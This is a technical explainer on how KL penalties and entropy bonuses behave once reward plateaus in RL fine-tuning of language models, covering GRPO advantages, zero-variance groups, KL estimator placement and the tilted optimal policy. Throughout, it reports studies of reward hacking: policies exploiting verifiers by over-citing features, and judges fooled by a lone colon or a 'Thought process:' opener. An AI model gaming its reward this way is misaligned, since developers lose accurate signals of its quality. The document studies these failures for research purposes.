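# KL penalties and entropy bonuses after the reward plateaus in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

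## The two regularizers and what it means for reward to plateau

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning happens late in a language model's training, when the model already writes fluent text. The model answers prompts, a scoring procedure grades the answers, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add two regularizers to the score, which restrain the optimization and contain no information about the task. The KL penalty lowers the score as the model drifts from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before RL. The entropy bonus raises the score when the answers stay varied.

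Early in a run, the reward climbs and the regularizers matter little. Once the reward plateaus, they account for more of the remaining change in the model. Because the reward is only a proxy for quality, some answers score well without being good. The question is whether, during the plateau, the regularizers pull the model back from such answers or allow new ones to appear.

### The training loop

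The model under training is the policy, written $\pi$: for each prompt $x$ it defines a probability distribution over responses $y$. A training step samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights $\theta$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the many published algorithms to one shape:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

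The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is the score of $y$ minus a baseline. The update makes $y$ more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on $y$ removes much of the update's noise without changing its average direction.

Older methods trained a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average:

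$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group of $G$ responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four had earned the same reward, every numerator would be zero and the task reward would contribute no gradient on that prompt. Groups are larger in practice. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question.

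### Where the score comes from, and why it is a proxy

Developers obtain rewards in roughly three ways. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and trained a reward model to predict which summary a person would choose. They then trained the policy to maximise the reward model's score. A programmatic verifier is simpler. It checks a final answer against the known solution or runs code against test cases. For open-ended work such as health advice, a judge (another language model) grades each response against a written rubric.

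All three kinds of scorer are proxy rewards. The true reward is the quality the developers want, which they cannot fully compute during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes each kind of scorer as a lossy compression of the true reward, and what is lost depends on the scorer. A learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it saw in training, and strong optimization moves the policy away from them. For this reason, the DeepSeek-R1 team, which had seen policies exploit neural reward models at scale, did not use them for its reasoning tasks.

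Judges also have biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, and the bias can be large. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a lone colon, or an empty opener such as "Thought process:", can get a positive verdict, with false-positive rates as high as 80%.

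Verifiers look safer but check little. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the gap between a verifier's reward and the true reward in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. Their model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action, and an exact procedure listed the features that determined each decision. A verifier that checked only the decision word ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

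An exploit, or reward hack, is a response that earns high proxy reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure. The same experiments include a clear example, in which a different verifier checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. A model can pass that test by citing nearly everything. After 150 training steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. This differs from overfitting because, as Lambert points out, an overfitted model fails on new examples of the task it trained on. Here the policy has improved at the proxy, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

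### KL divergence and entropy in a three-response world

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

It is zero when one response has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log N$, when $N$ responses are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

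It is zero when the two agree, and it grows fastest when the policy puts probability where the reference has little. (Names for this direction conflict: Lambert calls it the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same formula the forward KL.)

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: A is correct, B is an honest mistake, and C is an exploit that the scorer accepts. With natural logarithms:

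| | A | B | C | Entropy | KL to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.943 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.097 |
| Policy Q | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.802 | 0.236 |

For policy Q the KL terms are $0.7\ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236$ for A, $0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) = -0.139$ for B and $0.2\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.139$ for C.

P and Q have the same entropy because entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which response has which probability. The entropy bonus is therefore the same for both, even though one policy produces exploits twice as often. Their KL divergences differ, but only because C happens to be rare under the reference. If C had been common there, moving toward it would have added little to the KL penalty. Neither entropy nor KL divergence depends on which response is correct.

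A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the KL by averaging $\log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses the policy has just produced. The value for a single response can be negative (B gives −1.39 under policy Q), even though the KL itself cannot. DeepSeekMath uses an estimator with the same expected value that is never negative.

### The full objective, and how the two terms overlap

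With both regularizers in place, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\, H(\pi)$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two terms. Let the scorer give 1 to A and C and 0 to B. Policy P then earns a proxy reward of 0.8 and policy Q earns 0.9, although both give the correct answer 70% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ the objective comes to 0.798 for P and 0.884 for Q, so the exploiting policy still wins. The entropy terms cancel in the comparison, and $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.72 before P came out ahead.

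Published coefficients are far smaller, at 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1. They can't be compared directly with the toy numbers, because a real response runs to thousands of tokens and the effective strength depends on whether the code sums or averages the KL over them. Where the penalty is applied also matters. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, outside the advantage calculation.

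The two regularizers look like separate tools, but one contains the other. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of the KL gives

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

For policy Q the right-hand side is $0.802 - 1.037$, which is $-0.236$ after rounding, as it should be. So a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for producing text that the reference finds likely. Stiennon and colleagues made the same observation in 2020, giving as one purpose of their KL term that it "acts as an entropy bonus" and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Substituting the identity into the objective gives

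$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + (\alpha+\beta)\,H(\pi)$$

A run with $\alpha = 0$ therefore still has an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the reference policy's influence relative to that of the total entropy bonus.

Conversely, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution, up to a constant. If the reference is uniform over $N$ responses, then $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the constant $-\log N$, and the KL to it equals $\log N - H(\pi)$. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use this to treat both cases with one set of equations. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) adds that a uniform target is a less obvious choice when the space of actions is large. It is an odd choice for language because almost every string of random tokens is gibberish,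 so the entropy bonus pulls the policy toward noise, while a KL penalty toward a language-model reference pulls it toward fluent text.

The equivalence breaks down when responses vary in length. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the constant is $\log V$ per token, so its total grows with response length. A bonus on summed token entropy can therefore reward longer responses, while a summed KL penalty toward uniform would discourage them.

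### Three plateaus that look alike

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the average proxy reward barely changes. At least three different situations produce this flat reward curve.

Saturation is the simplest kind of plateau, in which nearly every sampled response already earns full reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained against the verifier that checked only the decision word, the proxy reward reached 1.000 almost at once, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. The explanations did not improve; their true reward went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within measurement error.

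In a balance plateau, the policy still samples higher-reward outputs, but the penalty offsets the gain from making them more likely. For Policy Q, shifting a small amount of probability from B to C raises the proxy reward by that amount and the KL by 2.08 times that amount. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.48$, the gain and the penalty are equal, so the shift stops. When every such shift has stopped, the policy has reached the optimum of the penalised objective, which is the reference policy reweighted toward high reward. The practical sign of balance is that the reward curve starts moving again when $\beta$ is lowered. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model to write GPU programs, may be an example. Reward flattened in a run with $\beta = 0.001$ compared with a run at zero. The paper interprets this as the penalty slowing learning, but a single ablation is not enough to distinguish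 a slow climb from a true standstill.

Stalling means that better-scoring responses exist but the policy almost never produces them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. Of 174,760 responses from the paper's untrained policy, 19 fell into any of 14 families of reward hack. At that rate, about one in 575 groups of 16 responses would contain a hack. The better-scoring responses that a stalled run rarely samples may be better solutions or exploits, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases. For runs where the solve rate is flat although the reward is nonzero, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's manual built from failed runs, recommends first checking whether the task is within the model's reach and how sparse the reward is.

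A single run can mix these. An average reward of 0.8 might mean that the policy always solves 80% of the prompts and never solves the rest, in which case every group has identical rewards and the task gradient is zero everywhere. It might also mean that the policy solves each prompt 80% of the time, in which case most groups still contribute to the gradient. Logging the share of groups with identical rewards distinguishes the two cases.

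A model can keep changing after its reward curve flattens. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the size of the gradient kept shrinking after the proxy reward saturated, so the weights were still moving toward a flatter region.

### Two rival expectations

One might expect the regularizers to act as a restoring force against reward hacking. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists mitigating reward hacking among the usual reasons for a KL penalty, along with stable training and fluent text. The argument looks strong on a saturated plateau, where the task gradient has vanished but the penalty still pulls the policy toward a reference policy in which exploits are typically rare. If this is right, the share of exploits among sampled responses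 should fall after the reward curve flattens.

The opposing expectation is that the regularizers do not rule out exploits, including ones that appear late. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the move is an improvement. The entropy bonus keeps the policy sampling unlikely responses, some of which may be exploits that training has not yet found. Hacking can start late. In the rubric experiments of Wang and colleagues, it began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the bias and the dataset.

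The KL penalty's pull toward the reference policy may also weaken just when it is needed. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies a policy that can decline to answer. It answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ is a trainable number that starts at $v_0$. The gradient of the KL penalty with respect to $v$ is $\sigma'(v)(v - v_0)$, and the pull weakens as the policy approaches certainty because $\sigma'(v)$ shrinks toward zero. If the reference answers half the time, the pull is $0.198\beta$ when the answering rate has dropped to 10%, and $0.007\beta$ when it has dropped to 0.1%. This result concerns abstention, not exploits, but the same logistic factor appears whenever a policy becomes nearly certain of a two-way choice.

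Which expectation is right probably depends on the type of plateau. If the reward has saturated, no task gradient opposes the KL penalty, so the penalty could pull the policy back from exploits. If learning has stalled, the policy has not yet learned the exploit, so the penalty has nothing to reverse.

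## Which gradients remain when every sample earns the same reward

Once the reward saturates, only the regularizers still change the policy on most prompts. The size and even the direction of their gradient depend on where the training code applies the KL penalty and which formula it uses to estimate the KL.

### The reward term in a zero-variance group

If all $G$ responses to a prompt earn the same reward $c$, the numerator and denominator of the GRPO advantage are both zero. Training code avoids computing 0/0 by setting the advantage to zero or by adding a small constant to the denominator, and the advantage is zero either way.

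GRPO puts these advantages into a clipped objective:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the response's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it, and the clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. If every $A_i$ is zero, the expression is zero for any weights, so its gradient is also zero. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove this as a lemma in *ExTra* and add that the only remaining gradient comes from the separate KL penalty, if the run has one. An entropy bonus in the loss would also still contribute a gradient, because it too is a separate term.

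The reward term contributes zero gradient for any value of the shared reward $c$, whether every sample in the group is wrong or every sample is correct. The same is true of a group with eight legitimate solutions and eight exploits that all pass the verifier, so the reward term neither reinforces nor suppresses the exploits.

If the policy passes a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of a zero-variance group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) sets out. The group size makes a large difference:

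| Pass rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

As a group approaches agreement, the reward term shrinks only partway, then drops to zero when every response earns the same reward. For binary rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the GRPO step on a prompt equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times a contrast between the correct and the incorrect responses, where $k$ is the number correct out of $G$ responses. With 16 responses, the factor is 0.5 when 8 are correct, 0.242 when 15 are correct, and 0 when all 16 are. A single response that differs from the rest therefore keeps the factor at almost half its maximum, and that response has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only correct one or −3.87 if it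 is the only incorrect one. Late in training, the task gradient probably comes from occasional large updates on a few prompts, while most groups contribute only regularization.

The model's behavior on a prompt with a zero-variance group can still change, because updates from other prompts change the same weights. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) similarly notes that updates on other responses can incidentally shift the probability of a response that no group has sampled, but that the reward gives this shift no systematic direction.

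### Training on problems that never split

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the case where all responses to a problem earn the same reward. The researchers sampled 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They kept 190 problems on which the responses were either all correct or all wrong, then tracked the advantages, the KL to the reference policy and the accuracy under GRPO on this subset. The paper's defaults were $\beta = 0.001$ and 8 responses per group. The advantage signal vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The researchers concluded that such problems mainly limit how far the policy deviates and do little to build capability.

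This confirms the algebra, but it is weak evidence that the KL penalty can undo an exploit. When a policy starts as a copy of the reference, every log-ratio is zero, and so is the gradient of the KL. Without a reward gradient, the policy stays roughly where it began, so there is no drift for the penalty to undo. A better test would train a policy until it exploits its reward and only then switch to zero-variance problems.

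The label "zero-variance" is also an estimate. A model that fails a problem 0.5% of the time still has about an 8% chance of passing it 512 times in a row, but about one in 25 groups of 8 samples would contain a failure.

### What dynamic sampling removes

Many training runs never use groups whose rewards are all equal. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards them and keeps sampling until the batch holds only groups with differing rewards, a method called dynamic sampling. This restores the task gradient, but if the loss includes a KL penalty, it also removes the discarded groups' contribution to that penalty.

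If 96 of the 128 groups in a batch have zero reward variance, then without filtering, all 128 contribute to the KL term but only 32 to the reward term. With filtering, the batch has 128 mixed groups that contribute to both, so the reward term becomes about four times as large relative to the KL term. A filtered run is therefore less regularized late in training than an unfiltered run with the same $\beta$.

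This proportion is realistic. In *Composition-RL* (2026), which used dynamic sampling, only about 3,000 of 12,000 prompts still contributed to training in the later stages. The remaining prompts are also a biased selection. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that a prompt stops contributing once its sampled rewards are all the same, so the prompts that train the model late in a run differ from those that trained it early. Some hard prompts start contributing late. Prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable still gained 0.042 reward per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for the learnable ones.

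An unwelcome side effect of the filter is that it discards any prompt on which an exploit succeeds every time, because the group's rewards have zero variance. No term in the loss then acts directly on that prompt, so the exploit can change only through updates to the shared weights from other prompts. DAPO itself has no KL penalty pulling the policy back toward the reference model, because its developers argue against using one, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

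### Rewards that almost agree

Exact ties are typical of verifiers that return 0 or 1. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so on a plateau its scores are close but not identical. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They define reward variance as the variance of the proxy reward across responses sampled from the policy for one prompt. Low variance means the reward model gives nearly the same score to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

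*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective* proves that low reward variance makes the objective flat, however accurate the reward model is. Training needs time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The gradient shrinks with the variance, and the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot quickly grow again.

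The bound covers any reward function, including the true reward, so it should also cover a function that equals 1 on exploits and 0 elsewhere. The expected value of that function is the exploit rate. If so, a flat objective delays exploits as well as improvements. But the theorem assumes that training starts at the reference policy, where the KL gradient is zero, so it applies to a run that has stalled near its starting point. A saturated policy may be far from the reference, where the KL penalty still has a gradient.

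Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions carry over to models of up to 8 billion parameters trained with sample-based gradient methods, among which they count GRPO. But GRPO standardises rewards, so rewards of 0.901, 0.902, 0.903 and 0.904 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34). Small differences between scores still produce full-sized updates, even when they come mostly from a judge's bias or noise. A run with graded rewards may therefore never reach the phase in which only the regularizers act.

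### Subtracting the KL before standardising

So far the KL penalty has been a separate term in the loss. Stiennon and colleagues instead subtracted it from the reward and used a learned baseline. If GRPO subtracts the penalty from the reward and every sample earns the same task reward, the samples' total rewards differ only in their KL penalties. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the KL coefficient, so changing the coefficient does not change the size of the advantages.

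Let four responses earn equal task rewards, and let their log-ratios $D_i = \log\pi(y_i) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$ be 2, 4, 6 and 8. The adjusted rewards are $c - \beta D_i$. Their mean is $c - 5\beta$ and their standard deviation is $2.236\beta$, so the first response gets

$$A_1 = \frac{(c - 2\beta) - (c - 5\beta)}{2.236\,\beta} = \frac{3\beta}{2.236\,\beta} = 1.34$$

and the other three get 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The coefficient has cancelled. The advantages are the same for $\beta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. With a constant of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.001$, for example, the first advantage falls only from 1.342 to 1.341.

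If the first two responses are correct and the last two wrong, with the same log-ratios and $\beta = 0.001$, the advantages become 1.002, 0.998, −0.998 and −1.002. The penalty separates the first two responses by 0.004 in this mixed group. In the zero-variance group it separated them by 0.89, more than 200 times as much. A penalty that has little effect while the reward is rising therefore determines the update on every saturated prompt.

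Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive the general rule. Write $K$ for the prompt's KL divergence. If the code subtracts the penalty first and standardises afterwards, the expected update is

$$\frac{1}{\tilde\sigma}\,\nabla(p - \beta K)$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the adjusted reward. The division was meant for the reward alone, but here it rescales the KL gradient too. For a binary reward and a small $\beta$, $\tilde\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the code multiplies the KL gradient by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That factor is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.9, 10 at 0.99 and 32 at 0.999, and it grows in the same way as the pass rate nears zero.

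The growth has a ceiling. Yao and colleagues give the variance of the adjusted reward as

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = p(1-p) - 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(r, D) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(D)$$

When $p$ reaches 0 or 1, only the last term is left, so $\tilde\sigma = \beta\,\text{std}(D)$. The effective KL coefficient is then $\beta/\tilde\sigma = 1/\text{std}(D)$, where $\beta$ has canceled as in the four-response example.

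When the reward saturates, the size of the drift from the reference cancels along with $\beta$, so the pull toward the reference does not weaken as the policy gets close to it. Log-ratios of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008 give the same four advantages as 2, 4, 6 and 8, so tiny random differences produce full-sized updates. The pull also depends only on how the reference ranks the responses in the group, so training reinforces an exploit if it happens to have the lowest log-ratio of the four.

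Yao and colleagues found that GRPO with the KL penalty in the reward collapsed on all three models they tested (Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base). Each group had only 5 responses, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 would produce a zero-variance group 59% of the time. The collapse fits the explanation above, but the experiments do not separate the effect of zero-variance groups from other possible causes.

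The remedy is to standardise the task reward alone and add the penalty afterwards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) recommends the same order for a per-prompt multiplier on binary rewards. The order matters because standardising a group's rewards removes any constant added to all of them and any positive factor that multiplies them all. An entropy bonus in the reward would also lose its coefficient.

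Hu and colleagues follow this order with a novelty bonus, which rewards correct responses that differ from earlier ones. When every response in a group is correct, the bonus is the only source of advantage. Used alone, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average single-sample accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 points over GRPO. A response counts as correct if the verifier accepts its answer, so a new way of exploiting the verifier would also earn the bonus.

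When the KL term is kept outside the standardisation, dividing by the standard deviation rescales only the reward term. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward term. *Plan-R1* (2025), which treats trajectory planning as language modelling, points out that developers tune $\beta$ with this amplification in place. If they later remove the division without adjusting anything else, the KL term can dominate and suppress learning.

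### Two estimators in two places

Two formulas are common for estimating the KL from sampled responses. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first estimator is the plain log-ratio, and the second is the DeepSeekMath version. Both average to the KL because $u$ averages to 1 over the policy's own responses. But training uses the gradient of the KL, and an estimator that averages to the KL can still have the wrong gradient.

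Changing the weights affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways: it changes the value of $k$ for each response, and it changes how often each response occurs. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$$

Differentiating $k$ as part of the loss gives only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$, because $k$ is then treated as a constant. Shah and colleagues work out both terms for both estimators.

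**$k_1$ in the loss.** The reference policy is fixed, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi(y)$. Its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y\nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On average, the KL penalty does not keep the policy close to the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Each update lowers the probability of the responses the policy sampled, and over many updates these changes cancel. The logged KL is still correct on average, so a developer could watch it rise without realising that the penalty is not limiting it.

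With $k_1$ in the reward, the loss term is zero, so the reward term is the entire gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi]$. The sample estimate of this gradient is unbiased if the code does not standardise the adjusted rewards.

**$k_3$ in the loss.** Differentiating gives $\nabla k_3 = (1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 averages to zero as before, and the $u$ converts an average over the policy into an average over the reference:

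$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k_3] = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL with its arguments swapped. It still pulls the policy toward the reference, but it is a biased estimate of the objective's KL gradient.

When $k_3$ is in the reward, its gradient term equals $\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, because the two terms must add up to the true gradient. The swapped KL therefore has the wrong sign.

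The three-response example shows how much this matters. Policy Q gives the correct answer A, the mistake B and the exploit C probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Let each response have its own logit, an adjustable number that raises the response's probability at the others' expense. The expected pushes on the three logits, in units of $\beta$ times the learning rate, are:

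| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward (true gradient) | −0.071 | +0.162 | −0.092 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.200 | +0.300 | −0.100 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | +0.129 | −0.138 | +0.008 |

The true gradient makes the exploit less likely, but it also makes the correct answer less likely and the mistake more likely, because the reference made that mistake often. Putting $k_3$ in the reward pushes all three probabilities away from their reference values. The mistake has become rare, so its $k_3$ value is large (1.61), and subtracting that value from the reward makes the mistake even rarer.

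The bias from using $k_3$ in the loss seems to avoid the weakening pull seen in the abstention example. In this example, the push on each logit is $\pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi$, the form that *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* uses for the KL term in GRPO. At the abstention example's answering rate of 0.1%, $k_3$ in the loss gives a pull of $0.499\beta$, compared with only $0.007\beta$ from the true gradient.

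In practice, most groups would not produce the larger pull, because nearly all of it comes from the one response in a thousand that answers, which carries a weight of about 499. A group of 16 contains no such response 98.4% of the time, and its pull is then about $0.0005\beta$. The same would be true of a policy that has become nearly certain of an exploit. Its zero-variance groups would contain almost nothing but the exploit, and the KL term would barely change the policy until an ordinary response was sampled.

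For responses with many tokens, the gradient of the $k_3$ loss differs from the true KL gradient in another way. The code usually applies $k_3$ to each token separately, and Yao and colleagues show that a penalty in the loss then leaves out how an early token affects the KL of later ones. Suppose the policy and the reference agree on a response's first token, but each of the next nine tokens has a log-ratio of 0.5. The $k_3$ loss gives the first token no penalty, while the true gradient gives it a penalty of $4.5\beta$, which is $\beta$ times the sum of the nine later log-ratios. This could matter for an exploit that begins with an ordinary-looking choice and becomes unusual only later.

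FRPO, the method Yao and colleagues propose, standardises the task reward, then subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onward. The penalty therefore stays proportional to $\beta$ even when every sample in a group earns the same reward. In such a group, with $\beta = 0.01$ and total log-ratios of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the samples' first tokens receive −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 and −0.08. On the 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO solved 63.9% of the AIME 2024 competition problems within 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% with the KL penalty in the loss and 53.1% with no KL penalty. On the 4-billion-parameter model, FRPO solved 41.1%, compared with 46.5% with the penalty in the loss.

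### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training problems with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled 5 responses per prompt and compared each reward with the average of the other four, without dividing by the standard deviation. This choice explains why training with the KL penalty in the reward worked for them but collapsed for Yao and colleagues.

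With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1, and the paper is inconsistent about 0.1, which is stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption. The runs described as stable in the text performed about as well as training with no KL penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero. The instability probably comes from noise, since the penalty's gradients on individual samples grow with $\beta$ even though they cancel on average.

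With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed fully or partly at every $\beta$. The remaining two combinations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, while for Llama it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the science questions. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone in a shorter run with Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$.

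Among the stable combinations, a smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy. When the same team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no KL penalty did best. These experiments measured accuracy with a verifier that the paper treats as an oracle, so they were unlikely to show whether a KL penalty helps against exploits. They do show that, depending on the implementation, a term called a "KL penalty" can restrain the policy, fail to restrain it, or push it in the wrong direction.

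The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model that generates responses lags behind the model that learns from them. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and $\beta = 0.005$. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. When training was unstable without a KL penalty, using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised it, but the other two combinations did not. No combination is exactly unbiased in this setting, because the responses no longer come from the current policy.

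## Where a KL-penalised policy comes to rest

A short calculation gives the policy's final distribution if the code computes the gradient of the KL penalty correctly, the run has no entropy bonus, and training continues until the policy stops changing. This distribution depends only on the reference policy, the proxy reward and $\beta$, so it shows which exploits the penalty can suppress.

### Deriving the tilted reference policy

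For a single prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the expected log-ratio. Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator does not sum to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives the tilted reference policy:

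$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With this definition the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) builds on this identity. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the tilted reference policy $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Although the penalty alone would pull the policy toward the reference, the combined objective pulls it toward $\pi^*$, which may produce many exploits.

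Taking the logarithm of the definition of $\pi^*$ and rearranging shows how the two forces cancel:

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log Z$$

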